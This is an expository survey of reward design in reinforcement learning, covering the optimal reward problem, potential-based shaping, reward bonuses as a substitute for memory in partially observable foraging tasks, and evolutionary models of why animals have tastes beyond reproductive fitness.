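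Sorg and colleagues tested this on random mazes, each a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. Falling into a pit also sent it back but gave no reward. Each move had a 20% chance of going sideways. The general reward had one adjustable number for every combination of square, action and next square, and the potential had one for every square. A gradient method tuned these numbers as the agent acted. For comparison, they also used leaf scores learned by SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, and the true V*.

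With Sparse Sampling and two samples per action, the agents with general rewards did better than those with learned leaf scores at every depth, and behaved close to optimally. The true V* worked better at depth 1 than at depth 3 because the extra levels added more noise than information.

The UCT experiments used deterministic mazes, which removed the sampling noise and left only the bias from poor early simulations. Each decision used 100 simulated sequences. Agents with the designer's reward improved as the sequences grew longer, but the tuned leaf scores worked better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5 they also beat V*, the true value of each state. The general rewards again came close to the optimum at all tested depths.

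These results probably overstate the advantage of general rewards somewhat. In the Sparse Sampling test, leaf scores from the gradient method did worse than those from SARSA, so the gradient method hadn't found the best ones. The general reward also had many more parameters to adjust.

### Othello

Sorg's Othello experiment removed that second difference. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, far too many to give each its own number, so both kinds of reward used the same 64 weights, one per square of the board. A position's score was the total weight of black's squares minus the total weight of white's. The potential-based reward added the change in this score on each move, while the general reward added the score after each move. If black takes a corner early in a simulated sequence and keeps it, the general reward counts that corner many times, while the potential-based reward counts it only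 once, at the end.

Black learned its weights over 50,000 games against a fixed white opponent. Both sides planned with UCT, simulating 100 sequences per move. A win counted 1 and a draw 0.5. White used the designer's reward and planned to the same depth as black, which was 2, 16 or 32 moves depending on the experiment.

At depth 2, the general reward was no better than the leaf scores, as expected when the search path is too short for it to have much effect. At depth 16, it beat every leaf score in the test, including one learned from a million games of self-play. At depth 32, the best general reward and the best leaf score were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suspects that 100 sequences are too few for a search that long, and that the estimates were too biased for either method to correct. More sequences might restore the difference, but Sorg did not test this.

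The depth-16 player with the general reward also scored about 0.94 per game against the depth-2 opponent. Against the same opponent, a depth-2 player with the self-play leaf score scored 0.88, but it simulated sequences only an eighth as long as the depth-16 player's, so the 0.06 difference can't be credited to the reward alone.

The leaf scores that SARSA learned improved black's play at first, then made it worse at depths 16 and 32. Sorg conjectures that this happened because SARSA approximates V* without accounting for the planner that will use the scores, whereas the gradient method evaluated each change by its effect on black's results. This explanation fits the maze results, where the tuned scores outperformed V*.

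The evidence for path dependence is solid in the mazes and more mixed in Othello, where general rewards won at one depth out of three. This shows that the best potential is not always the best reward. It is much less clear how often the difference would matter in a practical planner.

### A learner that sees only coarsely

Acrobot tests a different weakness. The arm hangs from a fixed shoulder, and the agent must swing the tip to one arm's length above the shoulder by applying torque only at the elbow. The agent observes the arm's full state, which consists of two angles and two speeds, but these vary continuously, so no table can list all their values. Sorg and colleagues' Q-learner divided each of the four ranges into k bins and spread its estimates over 48 overlapping layers of such bins. With few bins, the agent generalises from little experience but confuses situations that call for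 different actions. More bins reduce the confusion but slow learning, so the best k isn't obvious.

The designer wanted the agent to finish 50 swings in as few steps as possible, and the conventional reward is −1 per step. That tells the agent nothing about how it is doing until it first succeeds. The alternative rewards combined a constant with the height h of the tip, which runs from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The best reward was about

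−0.1 + h

at every resolution. It sped up learning in all cases except k = 2, where the learner's picture of the arm was too crude to make use of the height.

This reward gives the agent a positive amount for each step the tip is above 0.1, and reaching the goal ends the episode and stops these rewards. Because the learner did not discount future rewards, a perfect learner would keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 indefinitely instead of finishing, if the motor allowed it. The agent in the experiment evidently wasn't good enough to find this strategy, or the arm's mechanics ruled it out. The reward worked for this learner but could fail with a better one.

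An obvious alternative is shaping with the height as the potential. The agent would gain reward for each rise and lose it for each fall, so it would have no reason to linger. Sorg and colleagues searched only over the constant and the height itself, so it remains open whether this safer reward would have helped as much.

### When is shaping the better choice?

Shaping suits an agent that can reach the optimal policy but learns too slowly. A reasonable estimate of state values, used as the potential, gives the agent a head start, and the effect of errors in the estimate fades as the agent learns. Shaping also suits a designer who expects to reuse the reward with a stronger agent, because the potential matters less as the agent becomes more capable.

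The practical benefits of potential-based shaping can be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary bonuses for teaching a simulated humanoid robot to move, and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, its results depended much less on the size of the rewards, so it needed less tuning. The theorem holds whatever the size of the shaping rewards, and this seems to carry over into practice for a learner with enough time. The starving bird example shows that a planner with a short horizon can't assume that size won't matter.

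Preserving the optimum matters less if the agent will never reach it. At the middle horizons of Fish-or-Bait, the designer gained by changing the agent's goal, and a guarantee that the goal stays the same would have ruled out that change. Sorg criticizes shaping in general on similar grounds, because shaping theory refers to the environment and the designer's reward but not to the agent.

Researchers have also tried to combine the two approaches. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts complicated bonuses, including ones that depend on the agent's past, into a form that preserves the optimal policies. That would make something like the recency bonus safe for a strong learner. But the short-sighted bird needs the bonus for its whole life, and it isn't clear that a version designed to cancel out would still help it.

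### Shaping without the full state

So far we have assumed that the current state is available for computing the potential Φ. Under partial observability the agent doesn't have that state, so the designer must choose something else for Φ to depend on.

The cancellation itself doesn't require states. It works for any quantity that is settled before the agent picks its next action. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the entire list of states visited so far:

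F(hₜ, hₜ₊₁) = γ Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)

so that the potential can rise as the agent completes subgoals in a prescribed order. The same formula works for histories of observations and actions, and a potential on the latest observation is the special case that ignores everything earlier. In each case the return of every policy shifts by the same amount. This applies to policies without memory too, so the best memoryless policy remains the best of its kind.

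For a Q-learner that treats its latest observation as the state, adding a potential on observations is again equivalent to starting with a different table, because Wiewiora's proof by induction only compares two sets of updates and doesn't rely on the Markov property. Such a potential can speed up learning, but it assigns the same value to situations that look the same. A potential on histories can assign them different values. For a bird that can't see the worm, it could count the corridor ends the bird has checked since its last meal, so that the bird gets extra reward for visiting a new end but not for returning to an empty one. No starting table over observations could reproduce this, because the extra reward for the same step now depends on the past. The ranking of policies stays the same, but a learner without memory may settle on a different policy.

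The third option is a potential on the belief state. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) studies an agent that searches for the source of a smell using scattered traces in moving air, and keeps a probability for each possible location. The paper shows that a potential on these beliefs leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and argues that the ideal potential has the shape of the optimal value function, as it does when states are visible.

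Belief potentials are most useful to planners with short horizons. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues add a measure of belief quality to what the agent maximises, so that it can plan better without planning further. When the bird that cannot see the worm reaches the end of a corridor and finds it empty, it gets no meal but may learn where the worm must be. A shallow planner that counts only meals would give that outcome no value. If the potential is higher for more certain beliefs, the planner scores the outcome higher even when its search ends there.

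A potential on beliefs requires the agent to keep a belief state, which the planner has to update at every imagined step. A potential on observations takes almost no computation or memory by comparison, and one on histories takes as much as keeping the record it needs.

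## What helps an agent that cannot see the whole state?

An agent that sees only part of its world can keep a record of the past, or that record can be built into its reward function. Singh et al. and Sorg et al. tested the second approach. They let the bird that can't see the worm plan to unlimited depth, gave it no memory beyond its model, and searched for the reward function that got it the most worms.

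### Why the bird gets stuck

The bird observes which square it is on, whether that square has a worm, and whether it is hungry. That makes 15 possible observations: nine squares without a worm, three corridor ends with one, and the same three ends just after a meal. In the bird's model, each observation counts as a complete state, and an untried action changes nothing. After every step, the bird updates the model and takes the first action of the best plan.

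With the designer's reward, the bird has nothing to plan for until its first meal, so it wanders at random. Suppose it first eats at the end of the top corridor. The next worm must be in another corridor, but the model's counts mix visits before and after that meal, so the model still predicts a fair chance of food if the bird steps out of the square and back in.

The bird tries this and finds nothing, but its estimate of the chance of food falls slowly. After one success in 100 tries, the estimate is still 1%, while the true probability is zero until the bird eats somewhere else. If the bird has never eaten anywhere else, the model gives the other corridors no value except as a way back to the top. The bird therefore keeps stepping in and out, because an estimated 1% chance of food is better than none.

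Sorg reports that the bird tends to get stuck exploring the same location repeatedly. It eats about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, and fewer than two in a life 20 times as long. A bird that moves at random eats about 60 in 10,000 steps. Planning with this model is therefore worse than not planning, and Sorg found that birds with the designer's reward did better when they looked only one step ahead.

Potential-based shaping on observations would not get the bird unstuck, because it leaves the best plan in the model unchanged, and following that plan is what keeps the bird stuck. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward has to change the bird's behaviour permanently.

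### A reward for stale actions

The best reward they found was

0.147 × (1 if full, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

The second term is the recency bonus that helped the short-sighted bird, where c is again the number of steps since the bird last took the same action from the same observation. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the bird's choices, so the search only had to compare the weights' ratios and signs.

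The weighted bonus is about 0.49 (0.989 × 0.5) for an action the bird last took two steps ago and about 0.97 (0.989 × 0.98) for one it last took 50 steps ago. The difference is more than three times the reward for being full.

This bonus is enough to get the bird out of the top corridor. Stepping in and out repeats each action every two steps, so each step earns 0.49. A 1% chance of a meal adds only about 0.0015. Actions in a corridor that the bird hasn't visited for 50 steps earn 0.97 each. The model still predicts food where there is none, but the bonus outweighs the error.

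The bird plans as if the current bonuses were fixed, so it may plan to repeat one stale action forever. Once it takes that action, the bonus drops sharply and the bird makes a new plan. Singh and colleagues compare the result to depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The 0.147 term gives the bird a reason to eat when it lands on a worm; without it, the bird would eat only as a by-product of exploring.

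Sorg and colleagues measured the average number of worms per step over 200,000 steps, in 200 trials:

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Tuned reward | 0.0745 |
| Belief-state agent | 0.1153 |

Singh and colleagues instead counted worms over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, with the same tuned weights and no belief-state agent for comparison:

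| Agent | Worms per lifetime |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 60.5 |
| Designer's reward | 1.1 |
| Tuned reward | 408.7 |

The two experiments gave similar results for random movement but not for the tuned reward, with which agents got only 0.041 worms per step in the shorter lives. Early mistakes matter more in a short life, but neither paper explains why the difference is so large.

### How much is still missing?

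The belief-state agent reaches the optimal rate of one worm every 8⅔ steps, even though it has to learn its model of the hidden worm from experience. The bird with the tuned reward needs about 13.4 steps per worm, so it achieves roughly 65% of the optimal rate, up from almost nothing.

The order in which the tuned bird searches the corridors can't account for most of its shortfall. Even a bird that always walked straight to the farther of the two possible ends first would need only 9⅓ steps per worm. The tuned bird must lose at least four steps per worm in other ways, such as rechecking empty ends, bumping into walls or pecking at bare ground. When the bird hasn't taken these actions recently, the bonus rewards them just as much as checking a promising corridor.

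Other novelty bonuses can also favour variety over useful information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with a display and an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display stays dark, or keep the display running with random digits and colours. They analyse a bonus that shrinks as the agent sees the same observation more often. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus chooses the display, although it reveals nothing the agent didn't know.

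The recency bonus also uses memory. With 15 observations and five actions, it needs the time of last use for up to 75 observation-action pairs. The belief about the worm takes three numbers, although a belief-state agent also has to learn a more complicated model and plan with it. In this small world, then, the tuned reward moves memory into the reward function rather than removing the need for it.

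Sorg tested whether a reward without memory would be enough. Using a method that adjusts the reward while the bird is acting, he compared rewards based only on the current observation and action with rewards that included the recency bonus. Rewards without the bonus performed poorly, while those with it improved the bird's results at every planning depth he reports, though only slightly at depth 1. This is good evidence that the record of the past is what helps. It is weaker evidence that reward search is a general remedy, because the researchers chose the recency bonus themselves, knowing that the bird had to keep searching, and the automated search only set the bonus's weight.

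### Avoiding what the model cannot predict

Sorg and colleagues also tried keeping the bird away from places that its model gets wrong. In their Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners, and the bird always sees where the worm is. Two squares in the centre form a dark room, where the bird can't tell which square it is on. One move in ten goes in a random direction.

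The bird's model treats both dark squares as one place, so it predicts that a bird entering on one side will sometimes come out on the other. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps going in and out on the same side instead of walking around the room.

The new reward includes a penalty for model error. Whenever the bird takes an action, each outcome that the model considered possible gets an error of

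1 − p if it happened, and −p if it did not

where p is the probability the model gave it. The bird keeps a running average of these errors for each transition, moving it a tenth of the way towards the newest error each time. The penalty uses the square of that average.

Averaging the prediction errors before squaring them separates bad predictions from ordinary randomness. If a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 90%, the error is 0.1 when the move succeeds and −0.9 when it fails, so the errors average to zero. But suppose the model gives the bird a 50% chance of leaving the dark room on the far side, and the bird always leaves on the near side. The error for the far side is −0.5 every time, so the average moves towards −0.5 and its square towards 0.25.

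A new bird's model is inaccurate everywhere, so a penalty for model error alone could discourage it from learning. The reward also includes a small bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, and this bonus fades with experience. The best weights for the Dark Room were 0.267 for being full, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty. The model has three parts, for the bird's square, the worm's square and hunger, and the penalty averages their errors. A persistent location error of 0.5 lowers the reward by about 0.08 per step, or 30% of the reward for being full.

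The second world, Windy, has a fan in the bottom middle square that blows away from the worm. On that square, the bird's action fails 95% of the time and the wind pushes the bird back. The bird can see everything it needs to predict this, but its model assumes that its next square doesn't depend on where the worm is. With the designer's reward, the bird tries to push past the fan, even though the longer route around it is quicker.

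Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward for each world and tested both rewards in both worlds, along with a version that used the rounded weights 0.25, −1 and 0.05. The scores are worms per step over 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Reward tuned for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Reward tuned for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
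| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In Windy, the reward tuned for the Dark Room closed about 91% of the gap between the designer's reward and the best detour, compared with 96% for the reward tuned for Windy. The weights don't need to be exact, and the reward transfers because it is based on the bird's errors rather than on particular squares. But both worlds are tiny and were built to have a good detour. If the only route to the worm ran through the dark room, the same penalty could keep the bird from eating.

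The best detour isn't necessarily the best route. Sorg notes that a belief-state agent would probably walk through the dark room, but he didn't build one, so 0.0903 is only a lower bound on what a bird with memory could achieve. In Windy, memory wouldn't address the bird's problem, because the bird can already see the worm's position and needs a model that uses it.

### When is memory the better remedy?

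Memory can help only if the past contains useful information that the current observation lacks. Tao and colleagues propose testing this by training otherwise similar agents, some with more information about the state than others. If the better-informed agent does much better, they call the environment memory-improvable. In their benchmark of such environments, three learning algorithms with memory beat an agent that used only its current observation, but fell short of the better-informed agent.

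The comparison also guards against overestimating how much memory helps by recovering hidden information. In some simulated robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent networks beat even memoryless agents that saw the full state, so their advantage in those tasks can't have come only from filling in what was missing.

How much the past reveals depends on how the hidden state changes. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple memory with one number per hidden state. They proved that this memory can exactly reproduce the belief state when the hidden state follows a fixed, deterministic cycle. If the state departs from its usual course with a small probability of order ε, the memory's best guess is wrong at a rate of order ε log(1/ε), which matches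 the best possible filter. If the hidden state were drawn afresh at every step, remembering the past would not help to predict it. The worm stays in place between meals, so it helps to remember that a corridor was empty.

In one test of larger agents, an exploration bonus did not make up for missing memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compares five neural networks with memory and one without. In one task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers what it has tried can find the path by trial and error. Adding a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode raised the success rate of GatedDeltaNet, a recent network design, from 17% to 63%. The GRU, an older design, improved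 only from 14% to 18%, and the network without memory fell from 6% to zero.

Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that exploration and memory are "complements, not substitutes". That seems to contradict the foraging results, where a bonus made up for a bird's lack of memory. The results probably differ because their bonus only affected training. The memoryless network still chose each action from the current observation, so it could not take into account which steps it had already tried. The bird plans with its recency bonus at every step, so the record inside the bonus guides its search. The worm task also requires less memory, because the bird mainly has to avoid repeating itself, while an agent on the invisible path has to recall it square by square.

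A history-based reward is therefore a plausible substitute for memory when the agent uses the reward to plan as it acts and needs little more than a systematic search. An agent that has to recall particular facts needs memory, and reward design can help it learn to use that memory. When Malegaonkar and colleagues gave a small reward for each step forward along the invisible path, the success rate of another network, RetNet, rose from 16% to 75%. Adding the exploration bonus to this reward lowered the rate to 61%.

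A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path also cut every network's success to zero, even though it left the best policy unchanged. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe. Adding an exploration bonus restored the networks with memory to roughly their earlier results. The bird with the model-error penalty faces a similar danger, so it needs its novelty bonus.

Novelty rewards can train memory, because an agent that seeks new experiences has to know what it has already done. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language-model agent that explores web applications. The agent compresses each past step into a single vector and earns a reward when a step runs code that no earlier step has run. On ten unfamiliar applications, it averaged 20.7 rewarded steps out of 50. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,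 given its full history and screenshots, averaged 20.9 but used about 22 times as many input tokens. Two smaller open-model agents averaged 8.4 and 5.9, but their training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

Tian and colleagues insist that novelty must never renew, since renewal could let an agent collect rewards by cycling through a few familiar states. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that lasting bonuses can cause excessive exploration and pull the policy away from the optimum. The recency bonus, however, has to renew because a worm can return to a corridor that was empty before, whereas code that has run once is no longer new.

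An agent with memory also has to know when to forget. After each meal, the bird's list of empty corridors is out of date. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes in which every new instruction to turn left or right cancels the previous one. Older recurrent networks, which learn what to forget, handled such changes more reliably than transformers and newer structured memories.

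A memory can also preserve a mistake. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes language-model agents that draw a firm conclusion from partial evidence, store it and act on it, so that the error reinforces itself. It proposes that the agent instead store several possible conclusions with probabilities, similar to a belief state, and update them as evidence arrives. On average, this did better than established memory methods on tests of long conversations and simulated household tasks.

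## Why did evolution give animals tastes for more than offspring?

The recency bonus rewards the bird for something its designer doesn't count, and animals have tastes like this too. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet people enjoy food, warmth and a fine view for their own sake. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add that people today readily give up expected children to consume more of other things. An animal that cared only about descendants would treat food and sex as means to that end, so it isn't obvious why real animals want them for their own sake.

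An ecological approach to this puzzle treats natural selection as if it were a designer, although it has no intentions. Animals inherit tastes with small variations, and the tastes that lead to more descendants spread. An animal's tastes correspond to the agent's reward, and its fitness, or reproductive success, corresponds to the designer's return. Singh and colleagues judge a reward by the fitness it produces across a whole range of environments:

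R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ F(h) | M ∼ P, h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

The evolution of tastes is the optimal reward problem with two changes. The fitness F(h) of a life history h replaces the designer's return, and the environment M is now drawn from a distribution P. An animal inherits its tastes before it meets its environment, so they have to work wherever it might be born, and it has to learn whatever is specific to the environment it gets.

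### A taste that corrects a misjudgement

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain such tastes as corrections for faulty judgement. In their model, an animal makes a single decision, such as whether to eat a piece of food. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p. If it rejects, it does so with probability q. The true advantage of accepting is

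Δ = p − q

which varies from one situation to the next. The animal gets only a noisy signal of each probability and turns the two signals into estimates. The difference between these estimates, δ, is its own judgement of the advantage.

Reproducing is worth 1 to the animal and failing to reproduce is worth 0. The act of accepting is worth a further y, whatever comes of it, and this y is the taste. The animal compares y plus its first estimate with its second estimate, so it accepts when

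y + δ > 0

An animal with y = 0 cares only about reproducing. To find the y that leads to the most reproduction, let g(t) be the probability density of δ. The animal's overall chance of success is

W(y) = E[q] + ∫ E[Δ | δ = t] g(t) dt, over all t > −y

The first term is the chance it would have if it always rejected, and the integral adds the true advantage in the cases where it accepts. Raising y slightly changes only the decisions where δ was just short of −y, so

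W′(y) = E[Δ | δ = −y] g(−y)

and the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the average true advantage in the cases where the animal is undecided. A stronger taste would help if this average is positive, because the animal is turning down good options, and a weaker one would help if it is negative. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the average true advantage never falls as δ rises, so small inherited changes in y can reach the best value.

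Suppose that E[Δ | δ] = 0.1 + 0.5δ. The best taste y makes this expectation zero at δ = −y, so 0.1 − 0.5y = 0 and y = 0.2. If the animal estimates the advantage of eating at −0.1, eating raises its chance of success by 0.05 on average. An animal with y = 0 refuses the food, and one with y = 0.2 eats it. If the estimate is −0.3, the true advantage averages −0.05, and both animals rightly refuse.

This taste affects the animal's choice only when the animal is nearly undecided, and in those cases the animal underrates eating. The taste corrects that error rather than the average one. If δ averages 0.6, the true advantage averages only 0.4, so the animal usually overrates eating, and a correction for the average would make food less attractive. But in most of the cases where the animal overrates eating, it would eat anyway.

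The less informative the animal's judgement, the stronger the taste needs to be. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best y would be 1, and since δ cannot fall below −1, the animal would almost always accept. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds, and it is hard to imagine reliable evidence that not blinking would be a good idea.

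### When is it enough to care about offspring?

If an animal reads its signals perfectly, then E[Δ | δ = t] = t for every t, and the best y is 0. Its signals are noisy, so it will still make mistakes, but no taste can reduce them.

An animal that misjudges most situations may still do best with y = 0 if it happens to be right on average in the ones where it is undecided. Samuelson and Swinkels show that such cases are coincidences. An arbitrarily small change in the environment can end them, whereas an animal that needs a taste will still need one after any small enough change. This is why they say that y = 0 is "generically" best only for a flawless information processor.

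Selection can't always make a taste unnecessary by improving the animal's beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of success after accepting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The chance after rejecting is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The animal has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, and a higher signal always gives a higher estimate. Without a taste, it therefore accepts whenever the signal about accepting is higher, however much selection refines the rule.

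This animal succeeds 50% of the time, no better than if it always accepted. If it takes both signals at face value, the best taste is y = 1/3, which raises its success rate to 52.5%. An animal that knew the true chance after rejecting would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste recovers about 44% of the loss.

The argument depends on the animal having a single rule for all sources of information, because with a correct rule for each source it would need no taste for anything but offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any real animal's rules must be coarse compared with the situations it meets. Small mutations can make an animal like carrots a little more, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take a vastly larger search.

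### The steak on the table

A single taste for each kind of food may also be too coarse. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak within reach with a steak at the end of a hunt. A hunter can often learn about current conditions, such as where the game has moved. It is harder to judge whether skipping a meal is safe, because many good years don't rule out a famine next year. The best strength of desire for the same steak therefore differs between deciding whether to hunt and deciding whether to eat.

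Suppose evolution cannot produce a separate taste for hunted steak, but can attach a utility z to leaving food that is in plain view. If eating has utility y, the push towards accepting is y on the hunt and y − z at the table. In one numerical example, the chance of success after accepting averages 9/16 in both situations, but it ranges from 1/8 to 1 on the hunt and only from 3/8 to 3/4 at the table. Observing this chance exactly is more useful on the hunt, so the best push there is only 1/8, compared with 3/8 at the table. Setting y = 1/8 and z = −1/4 produces both.

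This looks like temptation. People with such tastes feel worse next to an uneaten steak than with no steak at all, and might avoid a steakhouse even if they were sure to order a salad. So the agent's reward can usefully depend on an option the agent did not take, even if the designer's reward does not. But the push isn't always stronger where information is poorer. In another example, the animal needs no push where its information is less useful, but needs discouragement where its information is more useful.

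### Too few offspring to learn from

The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model acts once and never learns. Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal that does learn still cannot rely on repeating whatever has produced the most offspring, because an individual has too few offspring to learn from.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a worked example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that tries each option once, commits to the one that did better and chooses at random after a tie will pick B a third of the time. It averages about 1.56 offspring from its final choice, while an animal born preferring A averages 1.67. If that difference persisted for ten generations, the second animal's line would be about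 twice as large as the first's.

Food arrives much more often than offspring, so an animal can learn which actions bring food. Natural selection among its ancestors has already set how much it values food. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson models an animal that chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. If its utility is the expected rate at which it produces offspring, a simple rule that uses no probabilities leads it to the better option. Conversely, any rule that does this for all possible payoffs must behave as if it used that utility function.

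Robson compares such a utility to the leaf scores that the chess program Deep Blue used. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* similarly argues that fitness takes longer than a lifetime to determine, so animals rely on nearer goals that give usable feedback.

In Robson's model, the animal doesn't know how food leads to offspring, so its utility for food has to reflect food's whole contribution to expected offspring. The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model understands more, so a taste only has to correct what the animal misjudges.

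Inherited tastes also matter more when animals can't learn about a danger from experience. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per try, but most people who eat one survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who keeps crossing the swamp gets no such warning and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. This may explain why many people fear snakes even when told the snakes are harmless, while few fear mushrooms.

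### Combining inherited and local knowledge

Rayo and Robson show that under some conditions a taste can do more than reduce mistakes: the animal can behave as well as if it knew everything its ancestors' experience could tell it. Suppose that it chooses an amount x, such as how much to eat, and that its fitness is −(x − σ)², where σ is the unknown ideal amount. There are two independent noisy readings of σ. The inherited reading s reflects generations of selection, and the animal cannot consult it directly. The local reading t is what the animal observes for itself. With no other information about σ, the best choice is a weighted average:

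x* = λs + (1 − λ)t

where λ is the precision of s divided by the combined precision of s and t, and precision is one over the variance. The animal makes this choice if it maximises the expected value, given t alone, of

U = −(x − σ)² − [λ / (1 − λ)] (x − s)²

The first term is fitness and the second is a taste for amounts close to s. Suppose the inherited reading is 10, the local reading is 16, and the inherited one is twice as precise. Then λ is 2/3 and the taste has a weight of 2. Apart from a constant, the animal's expected utility is −(x − 16)² − 2(x − 10)², which is highest at x = 12, the correct weighted average of the two readings. Because the animal likes amounts near 10, it can choose correctly without knowing that its ancestors did best there.

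Animals have stronger tastes where the information they inherit is more precise. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. An inherited fear of large carnivores can be strong because animals rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, but these depend on local conditions.

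They prove a more general version for several actions at once, provided that a higher σ makes more of every action worthwhile and that doing more of one action never makes another less worthwhile. In this setting, a utility for offspring alone is almost never optimal. The setting is favourable because the animal interprets its own observation correctly and its taste can vary with the exact amount it chooses. Samuelson and Swinkels's animal has neither advantage, so its taste usually doesn't remove all of the loss.

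### Learning to open boxes

Singh and colleagues tested a simulated agent that, unlike these animals, has to learn its way around. It lives in a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the grid's four corners hold a box, which gives six possible layouts, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move, open a box or eat. After the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat in that step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step, and in the basic version every closed box contains food.

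Fitness is the number of meals. The agent is a Q-learner that sees its own position, both boxes and whether it is hungry, so the environment is Markovian. In one condition, it lives for 10,000 steps and the closed boxes always contain food. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000.

Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's position. For comparison, they also found the best fitness-based reward, which depends only on whether the agent has just eaten. These are the results for the condition in which food appears late:

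| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

During the first half of its life, an agent with the fitness-based reward gets −0.01 at every step, whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, every action has the same true value of −1, so the agent can't learn which actions are useful. With the best reward, the agent loses 0.04 less whenever it opens a box. It therefore learns the way to the boxes and keeps opening them, so it is ready to eat when the food arrives.

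When food was available from the start, the best reward gave the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box while hungry. In both conditions, the best reward led to more meals than the best fitness-based reward, on average over 200 sampled environments. The fitness-based agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close, while the agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open more of the time but ate less.

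In all six layouts, food comes from opening a box, and the best reward favours doing so. The boxes' positions differ between layouts, so the agent learns them and stores them in its Q-values. Rayo and Robson's model has a similar division between inherited and local knowledge. Singh and colleagues doubt that potential-based shaping would work as well with the boxes, because its effect might fade before the food arrived.

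The search could find a reward for play because the researchers let the reward depend on the boxes and set the closing rate so that running between them would usually bring a meal. The experiment shows that selection for meals alone can favour a reward for an activity that brings no meals for half a lifetime, but it can't show that play in real animals evolved for this reason.

### Is curiosity a different kind of motive?

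Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it comes from a specific result, such as food, and intrinsic when the activity itself is rewarding. In 1950, Harry Harlow used the idea of an intrinsic drive to explain why rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Clark Hull's drive theory had traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger, or to things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them.

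Singh and colleagues cite evidence against explaining curiosity as a learned association. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Learned rewards also fade unless the animal keeps experiencing them with the original reward, whereas exploration stays rewarding.

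Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is as much a built-in reward as the pleasure of eating, and that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Evolution makes an activity rewarding if the reward leads to behaviour that increases fitness. People call the motivation extrinsic when the link between the activity and reproductive success is short, and intrinsic when it is long. Sex and childhood play are both distinct from reproductive success, though sex is more closely linked to it.

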